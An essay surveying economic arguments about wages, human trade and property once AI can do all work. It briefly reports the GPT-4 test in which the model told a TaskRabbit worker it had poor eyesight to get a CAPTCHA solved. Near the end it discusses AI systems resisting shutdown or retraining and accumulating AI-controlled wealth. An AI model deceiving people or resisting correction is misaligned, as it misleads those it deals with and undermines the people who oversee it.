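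Which of these happens depends on what limits the supply of AI. If the limit is chip factories, more land and power would not produce more AI, so AI companies would have little reason to outbid households for either. Smith thinks this is more likely. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have not changed much, which suggests that energy is not what makes computing power expensive. But humans designed and built those factories. AI that could do all human work could build them too, and the limit might then shift to energy or land.

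Markets have let richer buyers take necessities from poorer ones before. Smith mentions farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late nineteenth century. He expects governments to prevent this with AI. When he reposted the essay two years later, he added that it amounts to a case for some limit on data centres, so that they never take too much of the energy and land people need. His argument for good wages thus depends on either a lasting shortage of chips or a law. A law that keeps data centres off farmland would resemble the legal protection of a forager refuge, and someone would have to keep enforcing it.

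Automation can also make land more expensive without any data centres being built on it, because people may bid for land with the money they save on automated goods. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, automation raises the rent of a good in fixed supply if and only if it lowers total spending on the automated good. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on automated goods and their price halves. If it buys the same amount as before, it has $500 more to spend on housing, and so do its neighbours, so rents rise. If it buys three times as much, it spends $1,500 and has $500 less for housing.

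### Barnett's model

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the land problem into a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, which includes AI workers because AGI can replace a person in any task. K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other fixed factor. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output.

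In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That amount is

wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ·Wᶜ.

Suppose labour and capital both grow N-fold while land stays the same. The labour term multiplies the wage by Nᵃ⁻¹ and the capital term multiplies it by Nᵇ. Together they multiply it by Nᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹, which equals N⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1 and N is 1,000, this factor is about 0.5, so technology must double to keep wages from falling.

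This decline is slow relative to the growth that causes it. With c at 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth. With c at 0.3, they would have to grow about 2,000-fold. In this formula, c is also landowners' share of income, and it stays fixed. If land had no good substitute, that share would rise as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster than the formula implies.

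Wages could also fall sooner because AI workers may multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett notes that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour alone grows tenfold, wages fall to 40 per cent of their old level. If capital then grows tenfold too, they recover to about 80 per cent.

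Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to outweigh all this for many years, since AI would also do research, but he does not expect it to do so forever. Even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, every further increase in the number of AI workers lowers wages.

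Something similar held wages down before the Industrial Revolution, when population grew faster than farming improved. But wages then had a floor at subsistence, because when they fell below it, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. An AI worker needs only hardware and electricity, so its owners could profitably keep adding copies at a wage that would not feed a person, and the floor would become the cost of running an AI.

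Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with a person. His forecast covers only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could have other income.

#### The published replies

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, replied six days later in *The future of humanity is in management*. He agreed that comparative advantage does not determine how high wages will be, but asked why Barnett counts AI as labour rather than capital. He argued that AI is a machine that people invest in, and that machines have raised wages throughout the industrial era. But earlier machines usually needed human operators and AGI, by definition, does not, so calling it capital does not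 settle whether it will raise wages.

In *What about the horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects to a different assumption, that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers. Perfect substitution would require AI to be better than people by the same factor at every task. If one AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics and free AI for programming. Adding more AI then increases what a person can produce. Tabarrok admits that this increase may not raise wages, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

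Commenters on the essay doubted that imperfect substitution would help for long. One estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If owners can keep copying AI workers, they can eventually fill the economists' jobs too. But AI's uneven advantage across jobs still affects pay. Suppose a machine-hour costs $2, and AI is 1,000 times as productive as a person at programming but only twice as productive at economics. That person can earn at most a fifth of a cent an hour as a programmer and $1 an hour as an economist.

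### When wages rise and when they fall

The economist Philip Trammell explains the disagreement in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). He writes that in almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower labour's share of it. Total wages equal output multiplied by that share, so they could rise or fall.

The answer depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is whether people and machines are perfect substitutes or still make each other slightly more productive. The second is returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when labour and capital both double. Output doubles under constant returns but less than doubles under decreasing returns, for instance because land is running out. The table uses Trammell's example formulas for an economy with one worker, in which the number of machines, K, grows from 1 to 100.

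| Assumptions | Output | Wage with 1 machine | Wage with 100 machines | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes, constant returns | (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 | falls from 50% to 9% |
| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | K + L | 1 | 1 | falls from 50% to 1% |
| Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 | falls from 25% to 0.5% |

With constant returns, even a robot that does a person's job for a few cents' worth of electricity doesn't necessarily lower wages. Electricity becomes more valuable when it can do that work, so the owners of power stations can charge more for it. Trammell says many people who expect AI to ruin wages overlook this because they are thinking of a single industry. Adding many cheap translators lowers translators' pay, but if every industry gains workers, they also produce more of everything that translators buy.

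If returns are increasing because a larger economy allows more specialisation, wages rise whether substitution is perfect or imperfect. If returns are decreasing and substitution is imperfect, whether wages rise depends on which effect is stronger.

Constant returns do not always protect workers, though. Some capital, such as tools and offices, helps people work, while other capital can produce without workers. If the second kind improves much faster, investors move their money into it and leave workers with less equipment. In one of Trammell's examples, this pushes wages towards zero even though there is no shortage of land.

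Trammell thinks constant returns are a fair approximation for now, because payments for natural resources make up a fairly small share of output. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he finds them plausible in the long run. Trammell replied that he might even be the more pessimistic of the two, because capital could move away from workers. So they disagree less about the economics than about how soon land and energy will become scarce.

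### Wages as the price of saved computing

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, derives the wage ceiling from a more general model. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do any task with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. People then earn the value of the computing power their work saves, so they earn the most by specialising in whatever task would take AI the most computing power.

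Restrepo separates essential work, which would hold back growth if it did not expand, from non-essential work, which would not. Producing energy is essential in this sense, while hospitality and the arts are not. AI eventually does all the essential kinds of work, alone or alongside people. Some non-essential work may stay entirely human because so many people are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using a machine.

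The value of a unit of computing power falls as the stock grows, but it settles at a positive level. This partly supports Smith, who was right that it need not fall to zero. But neither this value nor wages keep rising as the economy grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might one day exist. On those figures, human brains would do far less than a trillionth of the world's computing.

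Restrepo nonetheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, go back to the old methods and produce more than they earn in the AGI economy. In an efficient economy, people would already have taken that opportunity, so total wages cannot have fallen below the old level. Individual workers can still lose. Someone with a skill that AI could not yet copy may have earned a large premium, which disappears as soon as AI can copy it.

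The zone without AGI plays the same role as the forest did for the Mbuti or the Agta, and it has the same weakness. Its residents need farmland and energy, and Restrepo writes that his argument fails if the economy depends on such scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AGI for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI could help increase the supply of energy and usable land. He also shows that wages and rents combined would still not fall. This is reassuring for a worker who owns some land, but a tenant could lose income while a landlord gained more than the tenant lost.

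### Human teams and AI firms

Most of these models treat an economy as a collection of tasks. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind (2026), starts instead from firms, in which people with different strengths work together. Its example has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly, and two coordinators who do both badly but help others cooperate. A copy of an AI costs 1 to run, and a person who does not take a job gets 0.25.

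| | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When the AI matches the average person, everybody keeps their job because a coder and a writer together are better than several copies of an all-rounder. But the AI firms' extra output lowers the price of what the humans make, so wages drop by about a third or more. With the more skilled AI, everybody still has work, and coordinators earn more than specialists because they make a team of these AIs more productive.

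A firm in this model will pay a person at most what it saves on machines by hiring them. Someone with the same abilities as the AI is worth 1 to the firm, the cost of running a copy. The wages in the bottom row are below 1 but above 0.25, so people accept them. If staying alive cost 1, however, a coder earning 0.39 could not live on that wage, despite having a job and a comparative advantage.

Imas and colleagues also consider the case where people can get 1 without a job and will not work for less. In one run, the AI's coding and writing improve while its coordination stays the same, and a firm that employs both humans and AI gradually replaces its specialists. In another, the AI gets better at coordinating, and all twelve specialists have work until AI firms become cheaper than human ones, at which point they all lose their jobs. Just before then, the specialists could not have told from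 full employment how close they were to losing their jobs.

Rising pay can be misleading too. In another example from Imas and colleagues, coordinators' wages first rise as firms grow larger and need more coordination, then fall as AI improves further. If the firms had not changed, those wages would have fallen all along. They present their examples as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the numbers depend on the abilities and costs they chose.

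### What happened to horses

The horse is the usual counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. The world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90 per cent fewer. Horses kept their comparative advantage, since using a horse for some hauling always meant giving up less than using a truck. But suppose a horse saved its owner $3 a day in truck hire, while its stable, feed and care cost $5. The owner would do better to sell it for slaughter and not breed another.

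The main problem was probably the land and labor that horses required, not their feed. Smith notes that calories became cheaper over time, while the city land used for stables and the time of the people who looked after the horses became more valuable in other uses. This resembles the bottom row of the food table, where machine-made food is cheap but rent is expensive.

One of Tabarrok's commenters points out that trains made horses' work more productive for a while, and that horses fared badly only once engines could do the rest of their work too. The coordinators in *Organizing Intelligence* go through a similar rise and fall. Human wages have risen alongside machines for two centuries, but this is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems, because machines have so far always left some essential work to people.

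Tabarrok gives several reasons why humans should do better than horses did. One is that he thinks engines were better than horses at everything by about the same factor, while AI's advantage over humans varies by task. Commenters disagreed about the engines, pointing out that horses can find their own food, heal and reproduce, which no engine can do, and that those advantages did not save most horses.

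His point about technology is stronger. A farmer whose horse-drawn plough becomes obsolete can learn to drive a tractor, but the horse cannot. This versatility has protected human workers through every earlier wave of automation, and it will continue to protect them as long as there are tasks that AI cannot do. It would help much less against AGI, which could learn the new task too.

The comparison with horses fails most clearly on who makes the decisions. A horse's earnings went to its owner, who decided whether to feed and breed it. Nobody owns a human worker, so a wage below subsistence would not by itself reduce the human population the way it reduced the number of horses. People can also vote for taxes on AI or limits on its use of land, as Smith expects them to.

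Horses also owned no share of the engines that replaced them, whereas humans own AI and could live on its profits even if their work earned almost nothing. Smith's essay assumes this ownership continues, and one of his worries is that AI will come to own itself.

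## What could humans sell that AI could not get more cheaply?

Unlike horses, which had little to sell but their strength, people can offer many other things, some of which might hold their value for longer. Forager trade lasted where the neighbours wanted a product, could not easily get it themselves and had no substitute. Anything humans sell to an AI economy has to meet the same three conditions, whether the buyer is a person who owns AI or an AI system buying for itself.

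### Would a far more capable buyer trade at all?

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people and ants would both gain from trade if they could communicate. She is responding to sceptics, who often say that AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost some $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes or chase other insects off crops. But nobody can tell them what to do or make them understand that payment would follow. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise.

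Grace concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people do. But AI might become very powerful well before that, and people would then have niche uses for a while. By her figures, a million ants could live well on $5 a day. A person needs housing, water and the produce of a good deal of farmland, so a buyer has to value one person's work much more than the ants' work before the pay covers subsistence.

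Although people can talk with AI systems, the time this takes could cost more than hiring a person saves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in 2026, suggested that future production would be organised around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people cannot read. Suppose a person can do a job for $5 that would cost an AI system $12, so hiring the person saves $7. If equipment worth $50 an hour stands idle for ten minutes while the person reads the instructions and answers, the wait costs $8.33, which is more than the saving. Trammell agreed with Patel, and added that a person who did the last tenth of a job more slowly or less reliably than the AI did the rest would make the whole product worse. Firms now hesitate to give AI nine tenths of a job for the same reason.

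A capable buyer can also look for a substitute for what it buys. People who could talk to ants might employ them to work in drains for some years, but only until somebody built a small enough robot. An AI system that does its own research could probably replace its human suppliers sooner than people could replace talking ants. Grace's argument makes some period of trade likely, but its length depends on the product.

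### Physical work while robots are scarce

Software can hire people through the same websites as anyone else. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a 2023 test in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and got the worker to solve a picture puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. The model needed help because it could not see the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. Models that could read pictures reached the public within a year, so people could not have relied on selling their eyesight to AI for long.

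Manual workers should stay in demand for longer, because companies have to manufacture each robot. While robots are scarce, a worker can charge up to the price of renting one, even if that is far more than the robot costs to build and run. Suppose a robot costs $3 per hour of work to build and run, but so few exist that they rent for $60 an hour. An electrician who works as fast as the robot can charge almost $60. But the robot's owner makes $57 an hour above cost, and that profit will pay for many new robot factories, which will make robots less scarce.

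Trammell gives a simple equation for how fast the stock of machines could grow in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026):

Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = sAKₜ − δKₜ.

K is the number of robots, and s is the share of their time spent building more robots. A is the number of robots one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else, and δ is the share of robots that wear out each year. Suppose A is 1.2 and δ is 0.2. If robots only build robots, their number doubles every year and grows a thousandfold in ten years. If they spend half their time building robots, their number grows by 40 per cent a year and the same increase takes about twenty years.

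The equation assumes that robots need no human help to reproduce. Until that is true, people will have to wire the factories, and they may be paid very well for it. But their work also helps make human labor unnecessary. The Agta hunters' trade with farmers was different, because selling a farmer a pig did not help him do without hunters.

### Checking AI's work and answering for it

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once machines can do most things cheaply, the scarce input is human time to check what they have done. They reject Restrepo's conclusion that people would not be missed. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of checking it depends on people:

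cost of checking = w × t / S.

Here w is the expert's rate of pay, t is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, and S is the expert's experience. The value of t may range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment. Experience helps because it often lets an expert foresee the result without waiting for it.

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, a mistake takes ten hours to appear, and the expert's experience, on some scale, is 5. A check then costs $200 ($100 × 10 ÷ 5), and a firm that values it at $300 will pay for it. If experts become scarce and their rate doubles, the check costs $400, and the firm releases the work unchecked. No machine has replaced the expert, but the firm goes without the check, which may suit it well if other people bear the damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect a growing range of work to be cheap for AI to do but too expensive for anyone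 to check.

Catalini, Hui and Wu also think the experts' position would weaken over time because of what they call the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects an AI system's work, the correction can become training data. In their model, doubling the stock of usable knowledge halves the cost of automating a task, so experts gradually train their own replacements.

A problem called the Missing Junior Loop affects the next generation. People learn to judge work by first doing a lot of it, and AI takes over the routine tasks on which beginners used to practise. The model multiplies study by practice, so someone with no practice gains no expertise however long they study. If existing expertise fades by 5 per cent a year (an invented figure) and nobody replaces it, half is gone in 14 years. The Agta lost their skill with the bow in much the same way, once boys no longer grew up hunting.

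*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes realistic simulators for beginners, and tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something an expert can read quickly. The tools could raise demand for human checkers by making more checks affordable, or lower it by reducing the human time each check takes. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. This is a good objection to having a model check a copy of itself, but it is weaker where an independent test exists, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line.

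Somebody also has to pay when unchecked or badly checked work does harm, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to take on this liability for a fee. Suppose one AI job in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million. The average loss is $100 a job, and an underwriter might charge $120 a job to cover the risk. But the underwriter needs to have $1 million available when a loss occurs. An expert with no savings cannot offer that, however well they know the work, so most of this income would go to people who already have wealth.

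#### Are beginners already losing work?

If the Missing Junior Loop had started, employers would be keeping their experienced staff but hiring fewer beginners in jobs that AI does well. There is some evidence of this in the United States. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms. By August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19 per cent.

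Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the government's monthly labour survey instead. They had language models rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could do, at four stages from before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. They then compared occupations by how much their exposure had risen. Where it rose more, total employment did not fall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026 for each extra 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Unemployment among them did not rise, which suggests that fewer young people were entering these occupations, not that employers were dismissing them.

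Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall. The pattern did not appear from 2017 to 2022, which counts against a long-running trend as the explanation. Remote work is harder to rule out, because adjusting for how common it was in each occupation removed up to half of the effect. Findings from other countries are mixed. Dominski and colleagues cite Nordic studies that found little effect on young workers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations, though the total number employed had not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring much, and young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

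The American decline also fits the Missing Junior Loop poorly. Most of it came from office support and customer service, and from young people without a degree. Technical occupations, where one would expect future expert checkers to train, contributed little. College graduates aged 30 to 49 did gain full-time positions in exposed occupations, which is consistent with experience becoming more valuable. Youth employment held up in healthcare and service jobs, where AI's abilities had advanced least, so physical work has been safer to sell so far.

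### Goods people want because a human made them

Humans could sell work in which the human is part of what the customer pays for. A robot could copy a dancer's every step, but it would not be a human dancer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls such work the "relational sector" and includes nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality as well as art. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began to hire more baristas.

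People say they care who made a thing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which the same painting or piece of music got lower ratings when it was labelled as machine-made. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans. But respondents did not have to pay anything, and the results change when people spend their own money.

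Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe it was by an acclaimed author. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. A randomly drawn price determined whether readers could buy the ending and how much they paid, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered only 0.2 cents less for the ending, a difference of 1.1 per cent that could easily be chance. Over a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even they did not pay more when they thought the author was human.

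While that experiment held the work constant, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) let humans and AI compete. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed small computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game between rounds. For the competing games, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and could not test anything. Players then stated what they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one it was based on.

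In the first study, players offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Professional designers and other creative workers did better than amateurs but worse than the AI. Telling players who had designed a game barely narrowed the AI's lead, from 6.8 cents to 6.0 cents. Telling them that the human designer would receive the money did not help either. Without a label, players could not tell human games from AI games, so anyone selling human work at a premium would also need a way to prove its origin.

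These results are bad news for human designers, though an AI agent had coded the games, so "human-made" was a weak description of them. The purchases were also tiny, and the designers were strangers to the buyers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might pay more if they knew the producer, or in markets such as music where people follow stars.

Imas and Graelin Mandel got a result more favourable to humans when they had people bid for physical art prints, varying the maker and the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to that of AI-made work. These percentages measure the value of uniqueness, not the whole premium for human art, but they suggest why the experiments disagree. Games and stories can be copied without limit, unlike a single print by a particular artist, and people seem to doubt that anything made by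 AI is unique. If so, people do pay a premium for human work, but for things a person can make only a few of.

#### Who would be buying?

Patel pointed out that only humans have this preference for dealing with humans. Machines that build factories for other machines have no use for a human barista. When asked about AI systems that buy things for their own benefit, Imas said he saw no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans.

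Suppose a group of people receives $1,000 each a year from the AI economy, perhaps as profits or a state allowance. They spend 60 cents of every dollar on one another's services and 40 cents on machine-made goods. Each 60 cents becomes somebody's wage, and that person spends it in the same proportions. Income per head settles at $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500, of which $1,500 is wages. Spending on machine-made goods is 40 per cent of the $2,500, or $1,000 per head, which equals the amount received from the AI economy.

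If they spent 90 cents of every dollar on one another, income would be $10,000 per head and wages $9,000. Nearly everyone might have a well-paid job, but the group could buy only $1,000 worth of machine-made food, power and medicine per head. If the outside money stopped, they could keep teaching and singing to each other, but they would have nothing to exchange for food. Human services can spread income from people who own AI to people who own nothing, which may matter a great deal to the second group, but they cannot bring in income from an AI economy that has no demand for them.

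Economists disagree about how large this internal market would be. Imas argues that people shift their spending towards human services as they get richer, just as Americans shifted away from food when farming became productive. Trammell shows in the Forethought essay that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. In his example, K units of machine-made goods give a person 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) units of satisfaction and L units of human services give 1 − e⁻ᴸ. Machines can thus provide ten times as much satisfaction as people ever could. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the last, and its price falls accordingly. With human services fixed at one unit, spending divides like this:

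| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell nonetheless doubts this will happen. The formula assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods, but inventors keep adding to that list. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of the country's output. Human services also take time to consume, so someone who could spend the evening on far better machine-made entertainment might not go to a play even if the ticket were free.

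Imas answers that performers are the wrong comparison, since care, education, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans. But patients pay nurses partly to get the dose right, and a machine may eventually do that better. Nobody knows how much of a nurse's pay is for being human. Imas told Patel that the data to answer such questions do not exist, and that researchers would have to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person in it.

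### Knowledge and data about people

The game designers expected to know better than the AI what other people like. Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's first study, the designers and the customers were the same people, so designers could have consulted their own taste. The designers changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. The AI's instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 60 for amateurs and 89 for professionals, and it may have won partly because it produced more ideas.

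AI learned what people like from records people left, and developers will go on wanting new records as tastes and illnesses change, but these would probably sell for little. A company can copy a data set and use it for ever, whereas a trader who had eaten an Agta hunter's pig had to come back for another. One person's data is also a close substitute for another's. If a company needs 10,000 medical histories and a million people have suitable ones, each seller can be undercut by somebody willing to take a little less. Many people already give such data away in return for free services. Companies also study their customers mostly to sell them things, so this trade too depends on humans having money from somewhere else.

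### Permissions only humans can give

Some work needs a person because the law requires one. Imas told Patel that clients hire lawyers partly because someone with a licence has to take responsibility for the advice. Judges, jurors, legislators and anyone who must consent to an operation are human for similar reasons. The AI economy may well be the buyer of this work. However capable it is, it cannot produce a valid human signature, because the law defines what counts as one.

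The price of a legally required human signature depends on how many people may provide it. If every shipment needed one and any adult could sign, competition would lower the fee until it barely paid for the signer's time. If only a hundred people held the licence, they could charge a great deal, up to the point where shipping companies found it cheaper to move to a country without the rule. Scarce licences therefore pay well but support few people, unless the holders have to share the fees.

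Trammell thinks all these requirements are transitional. People have changed their political arrangements many times, from forager bands to empires, and he expects political systems run by AI to displace the others once they are much more efficient. This is a forecast about competition between states, and states have sometimes kept inefficient rules for a very long time. But the signature is worth something only while a government enforces the rule requiring it. The San found this in the Central Kalahari, when they had a court judgment but no water. A government strong enough to enforce the rule could also charge AI companies directly and divide the money among its citizens, without requiring their signatures.

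## Could humans live on what they own?

People who have no work to sell could still live on rent and dividends. Unlike foragers or horses, people facing AI start out as the legal owners of the land, the companies and the AI itself. Governments could also tax the owners and pay an income to everybody else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of experts who expect AI to replace people at work without overturning the economy. Even those in this school who expect nearly complete replacement think humans will remain in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

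Whether a household could live on its property depends on how much it owns. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that workers have received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, which leaves about 40 per cent for owners of property. Suppose AI takes over all the work, output stays the same and everyone keeps the same share of the property. Property income then rises from 40 to 100 per cent of output, or two and a half times, so a household that used to get 40 per cent of its income from property breaks even. If output also grows tenfold, property income rises 25-fold, and a household that used to get only 4 per cent of its income from property breaks even, but one that owned no property still gets nothing.

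Moll, Rachel and Restrepo found that automation can widen wealth gaps because owners receive more of the gains (cited in Ruan, 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*).

### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

A household with property can still fall behind if other owners save more. Some of the wealth in an AI economy might be under the control of AI systems, either because they own it or because they run companies whose human shareholders have no real say. Suppose human wealth (H) and AI-controlled wealth (A) both earn a return of r per cent a year. Humans spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year, and the AI systems reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows at r − 2 per cent and AI-controlled wealth at r per cent, so after t years

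H/A = (H₀/A₀) × exp(−0.02t),

where H₀ and A₀ are the amounts at the start and exp is the exponential function. The ratio halves about every 35 years, whatever the return. Human wealth itself still grows as long as r is above 2. The table assumes a 5 per cent return and starts with humans owning 90 units of wealth out of 100.

| Years | Human wealth | AI-controlled wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
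| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 400 | 120 | 77% |
| 100 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 55% |
| 150 | 8,100 | 18,000 | 31% |
| 200 | 36,000 | 220,000 | 14% |

The assumption that AI systems reinvest everything may be wrong. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers. It would have to spend computing power on finding primes at some point, and if it spent 2 per cent of its wealth a year, the human and AI shares of wealth would stay the same. But AI systems might also be better investors. If they earned 6 per cent a year while humans earned 5, the ratio of human to AI wealth would halve about every 70 years. The same arithmetic applies among humans, since a billionaire who spends 0.1 per cent of a fortune each year will grow richer faster than a family that spends 2 per cent.

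A falling share of total wealth does not harm people who buy things that machines can make in any quantity. A family that earns a 5 per cent return and spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year can spend 20 times as much after a century, even if AI systems have become richer still. But if the supply of land and energy is limited, their prices may rise with total wealth. *Owning the Future*, by the British think tank IPPR, reported that the value of land in the United Kingdom had more than quintupled since 1995, outpacing the economy.

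Suppose a family has $1 million and spends $20,000 a year, including $5,000 on land and energy. AI systems control nearly all wealth, so the price of land and energy rises by 5 per cent a year while the family's budget rises by 3 per cent. After about 70 years, the budget has grown eightfold, to $160,000. The same land and energy now cost 32 times as much, which is also $160,000, so the family has nothing left for anything else. A family that owned its land from the start would avoid most of this increase, although a tax on the land's market value might force it to sell.

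A modest tax on AI-controlled wealth, paid out to humans, would stop the human share of all wealth from shrinking to nothing, provided that somebody can still collect the tax. Suppose governments set the tax at τ per cent a year, with τ below 2, and humans go on spending 2 per cent of their wealth a year. The human share then settles at τ/2. A tax of 1 per cent holds it at a half, and a tax of 0.1 per cent holds it at a twentieth.

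### Why would anyone respect human property?

A share certificate, like the Hadza's land certificate, protects its holder only while somebody enforces it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a common law could protect people's property even among AI systems far more capable than they are. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among such systems to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she mainly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to leave her savings alone. It matters little whether they need her work or share her tastes. AI systems would need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If they used the same law with humans, Hanson argues, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

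In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson adds that such AI systems would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. His claim depends on AI becoming powerful gradually and peacefully, staying well integrated into society and respecting the law at each step.

Retirees have other protection, though. Most workers expect to retire one day, many have retired parents, and retired people vote. But an AI system will never grow old and claim a human pension. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that law protects the weak as long as those who hold most of the power stay committed to it. Humans are probably safe if agents of any kind would have reason to keep that commitment, but the commitment may depend on human traits such as empathy and conformism.

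People have also maintained good laws among themselves while taking the property of others. European settlers in North America enforced one another's land deeds on land they had taken from Native Americans. Salib and Goldstein recount how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, but this mostly hurt people other than the inquisitors.

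In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and AI systems live intermingled, form alliances that include both, and use the same institutions, which would make it harder to single out one group. If most companies had both human and AI shareholders, anyone who wanted to cancel the human shares would first have to identify them, and the other shareholders might wonder whose shares would be next. This protection requires many AI systems with separate interests. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* objected that the fear is of a single centralised power, and that the law would have to prevent one from forming.

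#### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AI systems own property. Under current law, an AI system belongs to a company, which may switch it off or retrain it. A capable system with different goals would have reason to resist, and each side might attack because it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

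A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. For example, people could then sell an AI system computing time in return for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 from an attack, so both sides do better to keep trading.

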